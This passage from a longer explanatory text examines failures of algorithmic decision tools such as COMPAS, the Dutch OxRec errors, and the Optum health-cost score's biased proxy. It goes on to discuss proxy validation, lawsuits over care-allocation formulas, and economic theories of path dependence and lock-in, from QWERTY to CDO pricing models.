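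Criticism of the scores' accuracy looked harder to answer. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) asked people recruited online to predict from short descriptions which Broward County defendants would reoffend. The participants' pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

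However, the volunteers had the advantage of learning after each case whether they had been right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), by Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem, repeated the experiment and found that without this feedback, which judges rarely get, people did worse than the algorithm. So the evidence against COMPAS is fairly strong if the alternative is a simple public formula, but much weaker if the alternative is a judge with no formula, which is the comparison defenders usually have in mind.

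### A public formula that nobody checked

Errors can go unnoticed even when a formula is public. The formula for OxRec, a reoffending score that Oxford researchers developed, was public from the start. The Dutch probation service has used OxRec since 2018 when advising prosecutors and courts. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the service had never applied it correctly.

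The inspectors read the program code and found three errors that had been there since 2018. The formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison were swapped. The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. The weight for drug problems in the general formula was 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

The service had also altered the inputs. The original Swedish formula used migration background, but the service did not ask about it because Dutch law forbids direct distinctions by ethnicity. Instead, it gave every person 30.75% of the weight for that variable, matching the share of Swedish prisoners who had such a background. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness. Eleven of the thirteen remaining variables were defined differently than in Sweden. In a Dutch test before launch, the AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The developers lowered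 everybody's risk to match the Dutch reoffending rate but did not re-estimate the weights.

The inspectorate estimated that these faults put people in the wrong risk category, usually one that was too low, about 21% of the time for reoffending in general and 6% for violent reoffending. The estimate comes from a simulation that tested every possible combination of inputs, so the rate among real defendants may differ. Nobody knows how many sentences the faults affected. The government says it can't find out, because each recommendation also rested on a probation officer's judgement, which nobody can reconstruct now.

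In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, had already raised a different problem, warning that one input, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister said the score measured social and economic status. Neither reply addressed whether the score correlated with ethnicity. The service also said that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, it could have dropped the score with little loss of accuracy. Over the next five years, the service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination.

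This looks like a much clearer case of weak validation than Robodebt. No single person or body was responsible for the algorithms, knowledge about them was scattered across three organisations, and nobody tested the score again after launch. Testing the software against the published formula would have exposed the swapped formulas. Investigating van Dijck's complaint might also have exposed them, if the investigation had included running the code.

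Officers were supposed to compare the score with their own view, which could have worked as a check. But they filled in OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final judgement matched its category in 78% of cases. A training podcast told them their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, so they could hardly be expected to notice a faulty score.

The training may also have made OxRec harder to switch off. The inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025, but the service did not pause the score until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the earlier rate, officers would have used the score about 25,000 more times in those seven months. When a member of parliament asked why the pause had taken so long, the state secretary for justice said that a pause seems a small change but affects the daily work of many officers, who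 needed new working arrangements first (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Tweede Kamer, 2026). The same member also asked how many violent offenders had got out early because of the errors, which suggests who would be blamed if a release after the pause went wrong.

The Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) wants the pause to end once OxRec is repaired, because it considers the score good for efficiency and consistency.

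### What forty campaigns had in common

Robodebt, COMPAS and OxRec are three notorious cases from three countries. Johnson and colleagues' study of 40 campaigns is broader, though it has the selection problem already described. The researchers built a timeline for each case from news reports, court papers, research articles and social media posts, and sorted the events into recurring types. They compared algorithms that were dropped within days with those that lasted for months or years.

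Their six phases are discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. In Robodebt, the public's discovery came with the debt letters of 2016. Diagnosis means gathering evidence, as ProPublica did in Florida, and dissemination means getting it to a wider audience. Dialogue is the exchange with the algorithm's owner, who may deny the problem, as the Australian ministers did. The decision may be to repair the algorithm, abandon it or do nothing. Death covers what follows, including any attempt to put right past harm. Cases can skip phases or return to earlier ones, so the phases describe campaigns but don't predict how one will go.

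Consumer products were withdrawn faster than tools that agencies used on people who might not know about them. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can post a screenshot immediately, whereas a family under investigation may never learn that a score played a part. Algorithms were also harder to drop when more depended on them. After courts struck down formulas for allocating care, officials had to train human assessors quickly.

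Publicity could get a tool withdrawn very quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and it decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press story. Right after the story ran, a US senator had contacted the department with questions about racial bias. Complaints that companies settled in private were less likely to lead to a fix or a withdrawal. However, reporters may prefer stories about tools that are already in trouble, in which case those tools would have been dropped even without the coverage.

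Early notice gave critics a chance to act before anyone was hurt. When Missouri announced plans for a formula to allocate home care, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the formula would affect them. Robodebt's critics could not do this, because the proposal that went to Cabinet hid the averaging.

Owners chose to drop most of the abandoned algorithms, but only a few explained why in public, which limits what we can learn from the study about causes. Johnson and colleagues searched in English and relied on public sources, and they acknowledge that unreported motives, such as pressure from shareholders or financial forecasts, may have mattered. They identified their factors by reading and comparing hand-picked cases, so the factors are sensible hypotheses about what speeds up removal, but the size of any effect is unknown.

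### What it costs to win in court

When an agency won't drop a disputed score or rule, critics can sue, but this was the slowest route in the study. Arkansas used a formula to allocate home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and it severely cut many disabled people's hours of care. One of them asked the state to turn the formula off and return to human assessment. Nobody in the state could explain to this person why the hours had fallen. The state abandoned the formula about three years later, after a court invalidated it.

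After an algorithm cut people's home-care budgets in Idaho, their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on expert advice and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement. At an assumed $200 an hour, the time alone would be worth $400,000. Hardly anyone who needs home care could pay that much, so such cases depend on legal aid organisations deciding to take them.

The courts based their rulings on due process and administrative procedure, which concern how a state adopts and explains its rules. Lawyers can therefore win without proving that a formula is inaccurate, which helps when the formula is secret or the data are poor. But a state that loses such a case can follow the proper procedure and bring back a similar formula.

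Results for the people affected were uneven. Idaho's settlement guaranteed that people would keep their original budgets. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others whose care it had cut got nothing. The outside developer of Arkansas's formula, interRAI, did not have to contribute. Such a developer loses one customer at most and has little financial reason to warn its other customers.

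### Products that outlive their contracts

A city or state can end only its own use of a product. Dozens of American police departments bought PredPol's software, which predicted where crimes would happen. Palo Alto stopped using it, but public records later showed that the company had contracts with many other cities, including several contracts that had not been disclosed. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, PredPol changed its name to Geolitica. Its slogan changed from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing".

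In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property. It was still maintaining versions of the prediction software PredPol when Johnson and colleagues wrote their paper. They count PredPol among 24 abandoned algorithms because some police departments had dropped it.

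## How can a rule pass its tests and still pursue the wrong goal?

The Dutch inspectors found OxRec's programming errors by reading its code. Some rules pick the wrong people even though their software works as intended and their predictions come true at the expected rate in every group. This can happen whenever an institution tests a rule against the proxy its designers built it to predict.

### The algebra of a bad proxy

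Let Y be what the institution cares about, such as how ill a person is. Let P be the proxy, such as next year's medical bills, and S a score that predicts P. The usual calibration check takes people with the same score s and asks whether their average P is the same in groups A and B:

average of P at S = s in group A = average of P at S = s in group B

The institution needs this to be true of Y, and the equation for P doesn't guarantee it. Suppose each person's bills equal their number of illnesses times an amount k, so that P = k × Y, and k is smaller in group B because people there get less treatment for the same illness. A perfect prediction of bills means S = P, and therefore:

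Y = S ÷ k

When people are scored by their predicted bills, the group with the lower bill per illness is sicker at any given score. If each illness adds $2,000 to the bill in group A and $1,600 in group B, people with a score of $8,000 have four illnesses in group A and five in group B. A programme that accepts everyone with a score of $8,000 or more will accept people with four illnesses from group A but reject people with four illnesses from group B, because their bills come to only $6,400.

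This score predicts every bill correctly, so it ranks people perfectly by P and is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The problem is the difference in k, and nobody can estimate k without some measure of Y.

### The health-cost score

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They had data on its inputs, its predictions and patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers rarely get. The score was Impact Pro, from the health services company Optum, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white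 patients over black patients*.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

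Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function.

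Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

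In the study's best-known simulation, the researchers replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of those above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A repaired score would probably raise that share much less, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known when a score is calculated.

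A second experiment gives a better idea of what a repair could do. The researchers trained three new scores on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each score put in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
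| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to illness nearly doubled Black patients' share of the top group. The new top group accounted for less of the spending, so an organisation that mainly wants to find expensive patients faces a trade-off.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had enrolled the same number of people by predicted illness, the share would have been 29.2%.

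### What the vendor did next

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed their finding. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84% to 7,758. Obermeyer's team was working without pay to include the improvement in a future version of the algorithm.

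In public the company was more defensive. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the score did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the researchers had found the model "highly predictive of cost", Government Technology reports. This was true, but the score disadvantaged Black patients by predicting cost well. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the study's conclusion "misleading" because, it said, cost was only one of many things customers were supposed to consider, the most important being the doctor's expertise. But at the hospital in the study, doctors' judgement had made very little difference.

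It is unclear whether the improved target ever reached customers. Optum still sells Impact Pro. In 2024, Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk* promoted it both for finding the people who would benefit most from health programmes and for forecasting costs. In late 2025, Optum was still presenting it as a way to predict future risk. Insurers may forecast costs to set a budget, so this marketing doesn't show that customers still choose patients by cost.

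Other companies also sell tools that select patients by cost. A Solera Health press release in The National Law Review, online in 2025, advertises a product that finds patients whose costs will probably rise sharply within a year. One of the models in the Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026), written for Maryland's health programmes, instead predicts avoidable hospital stays, using a federal definition. The actuarial firm Milliman tested its own scores in 2020 with measures similar to those in the 2019 study. It had already left past costs out of the inputs, which is a different fix from changing what the model predicts.

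### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts have a harder version of this problem, because nobody records every crime. Scores such as COMPAS predict arrests, and people who commit the same offence aren't all equally likely to be arrested. For drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders, there is ample evidence that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested.

Researchers have therefore often tested scores against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined how well these arrests reflect actual offending, using about 3.5 million violent incidents recorded by police in 16 states. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they arrested white offenders more often, largely because arrest rates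 were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. A score trained on violent arrests could thus understate Black offenders' risk relative to white offenders', whereas critics usually argue that scores overstate it. Arrest rates also varied widely by place and type of offence, and the researchers warn that scores may severely underestimate reoffending by some groups, such as sex offenders.

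Restricting the target to violent arrests also leaves fewer cases to learn from. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a choice between more plentiful data on all arrests and more meaningful data on violent ones.

When the target is a proxy, even adding a relevant input can do harm. Suppose two men have three previous arrests each, but one lives where police patrol heavily. It takes fewer offences to collect three arrests there, so he has probably offended less than the other man. He is nevertheless more likely to be arrested again. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that leaving out an input like neighbourhood improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike, the input is linked to more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse.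 (The simplest form of their proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that input.)

Whether neighbourhood meets this condition depends on how strongly it affects offending itself. Arrest data can't settle that, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending to illustrate the result. But the usual test would favour including neighbourhood whether or not it meets the condition, because including it improves the prediction of arrests. OxRec's disputed neighbourhood score is an input of this kind.

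Courts also see outcomes only for the people they release. Suppose 100 defendants have a high score, judges release 60, and police rearrest 24 of them, a rate of 40%. The rate for all 100 would be 52% if 70% of the 40 people in jail would have been rearrested after release, and 32% if only 20% would have been. The test gives 40% in both cases. Lenders similarly can't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

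### A sepsis alarm that did worse outside the company's tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing it. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model. Epic's own studies at three sites put its AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests with a combined cohort of 922,754 and reported an AUC of 0.65, although results varied widely between hospitals.

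Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give some likely reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A score that rises at that point can look accurate in a test even though the doctor learns nothing new from it. The company's tests had also used outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria.

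Unlike the health-cost score, this model failed an ordinary ranking test when outsiders checked it against a clinical definition of sepsis. But hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

In 2022, Epic released a replacement that hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model, so this time the test supported the company's figures. When the researchers counted only the warnings that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, the new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

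Even a good AUC left many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting might miss many more cases or get far more alerts than it expected.

The improved test also relies on a proxy. It counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out sepsis that no doctor suspected. In August 2025, three years after the replacement came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original.

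### Pulse oximeters and the average error

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. This reading is a proxy too, but researchers can check it against a blood sample. Skin pigment can affect the reading, though, and a single accuracy figure for everybody can hide this.

Manufacturers commonly report the root-mean-square error. They square each error, take the average and then take the square root. Suppose a device is wrong by 1 percentage point on lighter skin, which accounts for 85% of the test readings, and by 4 points on darker skin, which accounts for the other 15%:

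√(0.85 × 1² + 0.15 × 4²) = √3.25 = 1.8

The overall error of 1.8 points looks acceptable even though the error on darker skin is more than twice as large. Squaring also removes the direction of an error. Readings that are too high are more dangerous because they can conceal a shortage of oxygen.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first warned about accuracy problems in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it proposed new recommendations for testing and labelling, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation (Federal Register, 2025). It also recommended that manufacturers check devices already on the market for differences in performance and send the agency the results.

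The FDA has not yet adopted these recommendations. Its *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft marked as not for implementation, and even a final version would not be binding. The guidance it would replace dates from March 2013. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the oximeter guidance as "under construction". The fiscal 2027 plan, published in October 2026, moved the final version up to the second tier of priorities, which the agency will publish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

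Manufacturers can improve their devices without waiting for it. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports that in July 2026 the FDA cleared a Philips sensor for which the company advertises a root-mean-square error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. Hospitals would still need separate figures for lighter and darker skin to know whether the sensor works equally well on both.

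### Why a proxy test is reassuring

Insurance claims already contain every patient's costs, so a developer can cheaply test a cost-prediction score on millions of people. Claims also list diagnoses, but testing the score against how severe people's illnesses are requires laboratory results from medical records, which may belong to another organisation.

A shared test also lets buyers compare products. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used health scores by how accurately they predicted costs. A vendor that changed its target from cost to illness would look worse in such a comparison. In the experiment with three targets, the 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost score accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the top 3% under the illness score. The standard test therefore gave vendors a commercial reason to keep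 the wrong target. Lenders' ranking tests also make comparison easy, but errors that affect a small group barely change the results.

An accepted test can protect a disputed rule even if it measures the right thing. For example, the kidney equation's fit to measured filtration protected its race term. Critics who object to a rule on other grounds have to persuade the institution that its usual test is not enough, which is harder than pointing to a bad result.

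### What would expose a bad proxy

Institutions can't do without proxies. Health, for example, has no single measure. Even a count of chronic conditions is a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. If Black patients miss diagnoses more often for this reason, the 2019 study may have understated the gap in illness. The hospital wanted to find the people who would benefit most from extra help, and it assumed that these were the sickest.

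The programmes exist partly to save money, which is a reason to predict costs. Avoidable costs would suit that aim better than total costs, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care. In criminal justice, even if arrests for violent crime are the least biased measure available, as their defenders say, that does not make them accurate enough to decide whether someone goes to jail.

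A useful test compares people in different groups who have the same score, using a second measure of what the proxy stands for. The second measure can be imperfect, but its errors must have different causes from the proxy's. Blood tests worked as the second measure in the health-cost study because a blood sugar reading doesn't go down when a hospital spends less on a patient.

Surveys can do something similar for crime. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate what share of offences lead to arrest in each group, then divides each group's arrests by that share. If 10% of offences lead to arrest, 20 arrests imply about 200 offences. People may also misreport crimes in surveys, but their errors probably follow police patrols less closely than arrest records do.

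An institution without a second measure can at least check whether a score predicts something it shouldn't. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for this. The test recalibrates the score for each outcome, then checks whether the errors are reliably smaller for the intended outcome than for the unwanted one. In one example, a model used admission test scores and college grades to predict law students' first-year grades. It predicted the students' race (AUC 0.89) better than those grades (AUC 0.63), and it failed the test for race.

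COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for predicting re-arrest and 0.69 for predicting whether the defendant was under 25. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted youth. Coston treats this result as inconclusive, not as proof that the score only identifies young people. Even if COMPAS had passed, the test would not have shown that re-arrest is a good proxy for crime. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail.

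Better measures need not cover everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, and detected the distortion in health-cost data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. A hospital could afford to collect better information on that many people. The method can choose only among recorded outcomes, but even insurance claims include several, because they list diagnoses as well as costs.

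## How do early choices become costly to undo?

A hospital can learn that a score it uses predicts the wrong thing and still find the score expensive to change, because its software, contracts and staff training are all built around it. This is an example of path dependence, an idea that the Stanford economists Brian Arthur and Paul David made famous in the 1980s. Critics soon objected that it explains much less than it seems to.

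### Arthur's model

In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. He described it in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals rejected the work over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

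In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of two kinds of adopter, R and S, choose between options A and B in random order. R adopters naturally prefer A, and S adopters prefer B. An option's value to an adopter is a + r × n, where a is how well it suits that kind of adopter, n is the number of people who have already chosen it, and r is the value each of them adds.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
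| R adopter | 9 + 2 for each earlier A | 6 + 2 for each earlier B |
| S adopter | 4 + 2 for each earlier A | 9 + 2 for each earlier B |

B is the better option overall because, if both were equally popular, an S adopter would lose 5 by using A instead of B, while an R adopter would lose only 3 by using B instead of A. Suppose the first seven people arrive in this order:

| Arrival | Kind | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead |
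|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 9 | 6 | A | 1 |
| 2 | R | 11 | 6 | A | 2 |
| 3 | S | 8 | 9 | B | 1 |
| 4 | R | 13 | 8 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 15 | 8 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |
| 7 | S | 14 | 11 | A | 5 |

The sixth person would have preferred B if the two had been equally popular, but chooses A because four people already use it. Everyone who arrives later also chooses A, which widens its lead. With these numbers, S adopters give up on B once A leads by three, and R adopters give up on A once B leads by two. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one at random, as in a coin-tossing game, and it eventually reaches one of those two points. A, the worse option, has a 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%, chance of getting there first, even though every adopter chooses what is best for them at the time.

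Reversing A's lead takes a large subsidy. Once A leads by 50, it is worth 95 more than B to an S adopter and 103 more to an R adopter. A subsidy of 90 for choosing B would therefore change no one's choice, while a subsidy of 110 would persuade both types to choose B, which would eventually take the lead.

The result depends on benefits that keep growing with adoption. If they level off, both technologies can survive. Some technologies get worse with adoption, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, and then the market settles into a predictable split. The model also assumes that adopters can't wait or look ahead, and that nobody owns either technology.

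Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than his model. An option wins because it suits the conditions of its time, but by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. The old mortgage score is probably another example, since it could have lasted so long even if it was a good choice when lenders first built their systems around it.

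### The keyboard

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY typewriter layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Some rival machines had no arms to jam and offered a layout whose home row contained ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

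According to David, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which was designed for Remington's keyboard and arrived late in the 1880s. Typists benefited more from learning a layout that many offices had, and offices got more value from typewriters that typists already knew how to use. Retraining a typist was expensive, but a manufacturer could rearrange the keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well. Something similar happened with medical debt, which credit bureaus could delete from their files far more easily than lenders could change the scores they used.

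David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong layout. August Dvorak had patented a different one in 1932, and according to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days. If so, employers had been wasting money for decades by not switching.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy had picked only fourteen typists for its 1944 retraining study, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, and Dvorak was the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert. The Navy also used speeds on the first and last days of training for the Dvorak group, but averages over the first four and last four days for the QWERTY group, which hid some of the QWERTY group's improvement.

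*Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a more careful test, which Earle Strong ran for the US government's General Services Administration. Typists retrained on Dvorak needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside QWERTY typists of equal ability, and Dvorak showed no advantage. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient answers to the technical problems of their day. The keyboard therefore illustrates well how people come to depend on each other's choices, but it is poor evidence that this dependence left them with a bad layout.

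### Which errors count as failures?

Five years after their keyboard paper, Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence and illustrated them with two home video formats, VHS and Beta. VHS won, though many people believe Beta was better.

| Degree | What it means | What it would mean for video |
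|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but does no harm | The formats were equally good and VHS won by chance |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Beta later proved better, to everyone's surprise |
| Third | People knew, or could have found out, that another choice was worth its cost, and didn't make it | Switching to Beta would have repaid its cost, but everyone stayed with VHS |

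Liebowitz and Margolis regard only third-degree path dependence as a failure, because almost everything durable shows the first degree and the second is bad luck. They also count the cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. In their view, a lender makes no mistake by keeping an old score if replacing it would cost more than the lender would gain.

They think third-degree cases are rare because somebody can usually make money by preventing them. In the invented example, the owner of B could have paid the first R adopter slightly more than 3 to choose it. B would then have been worth 8 to the second adopter and A 9, so a payment of slightly more than 1 would have been enough. With B two ahead, every later arrival would have chosen it without payment. The owner of A could have offered payments too, but B creates more value overall, so its owner could afford to pay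 more. If nobody knew B was better, nobody could have done this, but then the error was unavoidable.

Their account of the video market supports their argument. Sony put Beta on sale in 1975, two years before VHS reached American shops. But VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape, which suited buyers who wanted to record whole films and football games. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States. An early lead didn't protect Beta from a rival that buyers preferred and whose owners were willing to spend money promoting it.

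This objection is stronger against the claim that markets often get stuck with bad products than against the claim that they sometimes do, because Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people can fail to coordinate. A railway benefits from sharing a track gauge with its neighbours, as *Path Dependence* points out, so it may keep a poor gauge even when all of them would be willing to switch together. A technology's owners don't always help users coordinate. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, argue that dominant firms often profit from keeping their products incompatible with others, and probably choose incompatibility too often. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, takes the opposite view and considers much of the evidence for technological lock-in flawed.

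Public rules are further from the setting Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind. In a later encyclopedia entry, they limited their negative finding to private markets and added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known" (Margolis and Liebowitz 1998).

### Why politics makes it worse

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues that four conditions Arthur had identified as sources of growing benefits are all common in politics. An option may be expensive to set up, people may get better at using it, it may work better when others use it too, and people may back it because they expect it to win. A benefits system, for example, is costly to build, and its staff take years to learn it.

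He also uses an urn to illustrate why timing matters. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, one more draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. Likewise, an objection to a formula is easiest to act on before anyone has built anything on it.

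Pierson replies to Liebowitz and Margolis that their remedy needs an owner who can profit from the better option, and nobody can patent an institution and collect the gains. The race-free kidney equation had no such owner, so a patient charity and a professional society had to make the case for it. FICO and VantageScore, by contrast, both had companies lobbying for them. Pierson also defends studying errors that nobody could have foreseen, because they help explain why a country has the institutions it has, even though they may not be anyone's fault.

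Early choices are harder to reverse in politics than in business for several reasons. People who win an early contest can use the powers of office to make the next challenge harder. Evidence of a mistake also arrives more slowly, because an agency has no sales to fall when it adopts a bad rule, and its results usually have many causes. Politicians who may soon leave office have little reason to accept trouble now for benefits that come later. The designers of political institutions also often make them hard to change on purpose. For instance, some US states wrote an edition of the American Medical Association's disability guide into law, so replacing an outdated lung standard in those states takes a vote of the legislature.

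These are good reasons to expect public rules to outlast private ones, but Pierson doesn't measure how much longer they last. Powerful defenders and slow-emerging evidence would also help a bad rule survive, even if it never became harder to replace. Robodebt may be an example. Ministers defended it and its victims' successful appeals stayed out of public view, but it was easy to stop once the government decided to.

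### A formula its own users distrusted

Investment banks provide better evidence of people holding each other to a flawed choice. In the 2000s they traded CDOs (collateralised debt obligations), which are claims on a pool of loans or bonds. A bank divides the pool into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only if very many borrowers default.

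The value of each tranche depends on whether borrowers tend to default together. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, there will be about five, and hardly ever more than a dozen, so the top tranche is very safe. If the borrowers either all default or all repay, there is a 5% chance that every loan defaults and the top tranche takes losses too. The Gaussian copula was the standard formula for turning an assumed correlation between borrowers into a range of likely losses.

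MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (profit and loss), drew on 114 interviews, including 29 with the specialists who built and ran such models. They paid most attention to five specialists who had given an opinion of the formula before the financial crisis, when hindsight could not have coloured their answers. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to the formula. All five mentioned the same defect. The formula assumes one level of correlation for the whole pool, but users had to enter a different level for each tranche to match market prices.

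Until about 2005 there was no adequate alternative. Several then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a fairly small participant, that adopted a radically different model. The others had practical reasons to stay:

- Traders negotiated complex deals by agreeing on a correlation, which meant something only if both sides used a similar formula.
- A trader who sold a ten-year deal for 100 when it was worth 95 wanted to count the whole profit of 5 towards this year's bonus, not 0.5 a year for ten years. Auditors were more likely to allow this if the valuation came from the market's standard model.
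- Risk controllers used the standard formula to judge whether a trader had offset the risks of a deal. A trader with a better model would have appeared to be taking dangerous positions.

One specialist imagined inventing a much better model. Other banks would go on setting prices with the old one, so his bank could lose money for years, and he would be proved right only after he had left. J.P. Morgan was in this position with the version of the formula that became standard. Its staff developed it but did not use it internally until about a year later, and then, one of them said, "because everyone else did".

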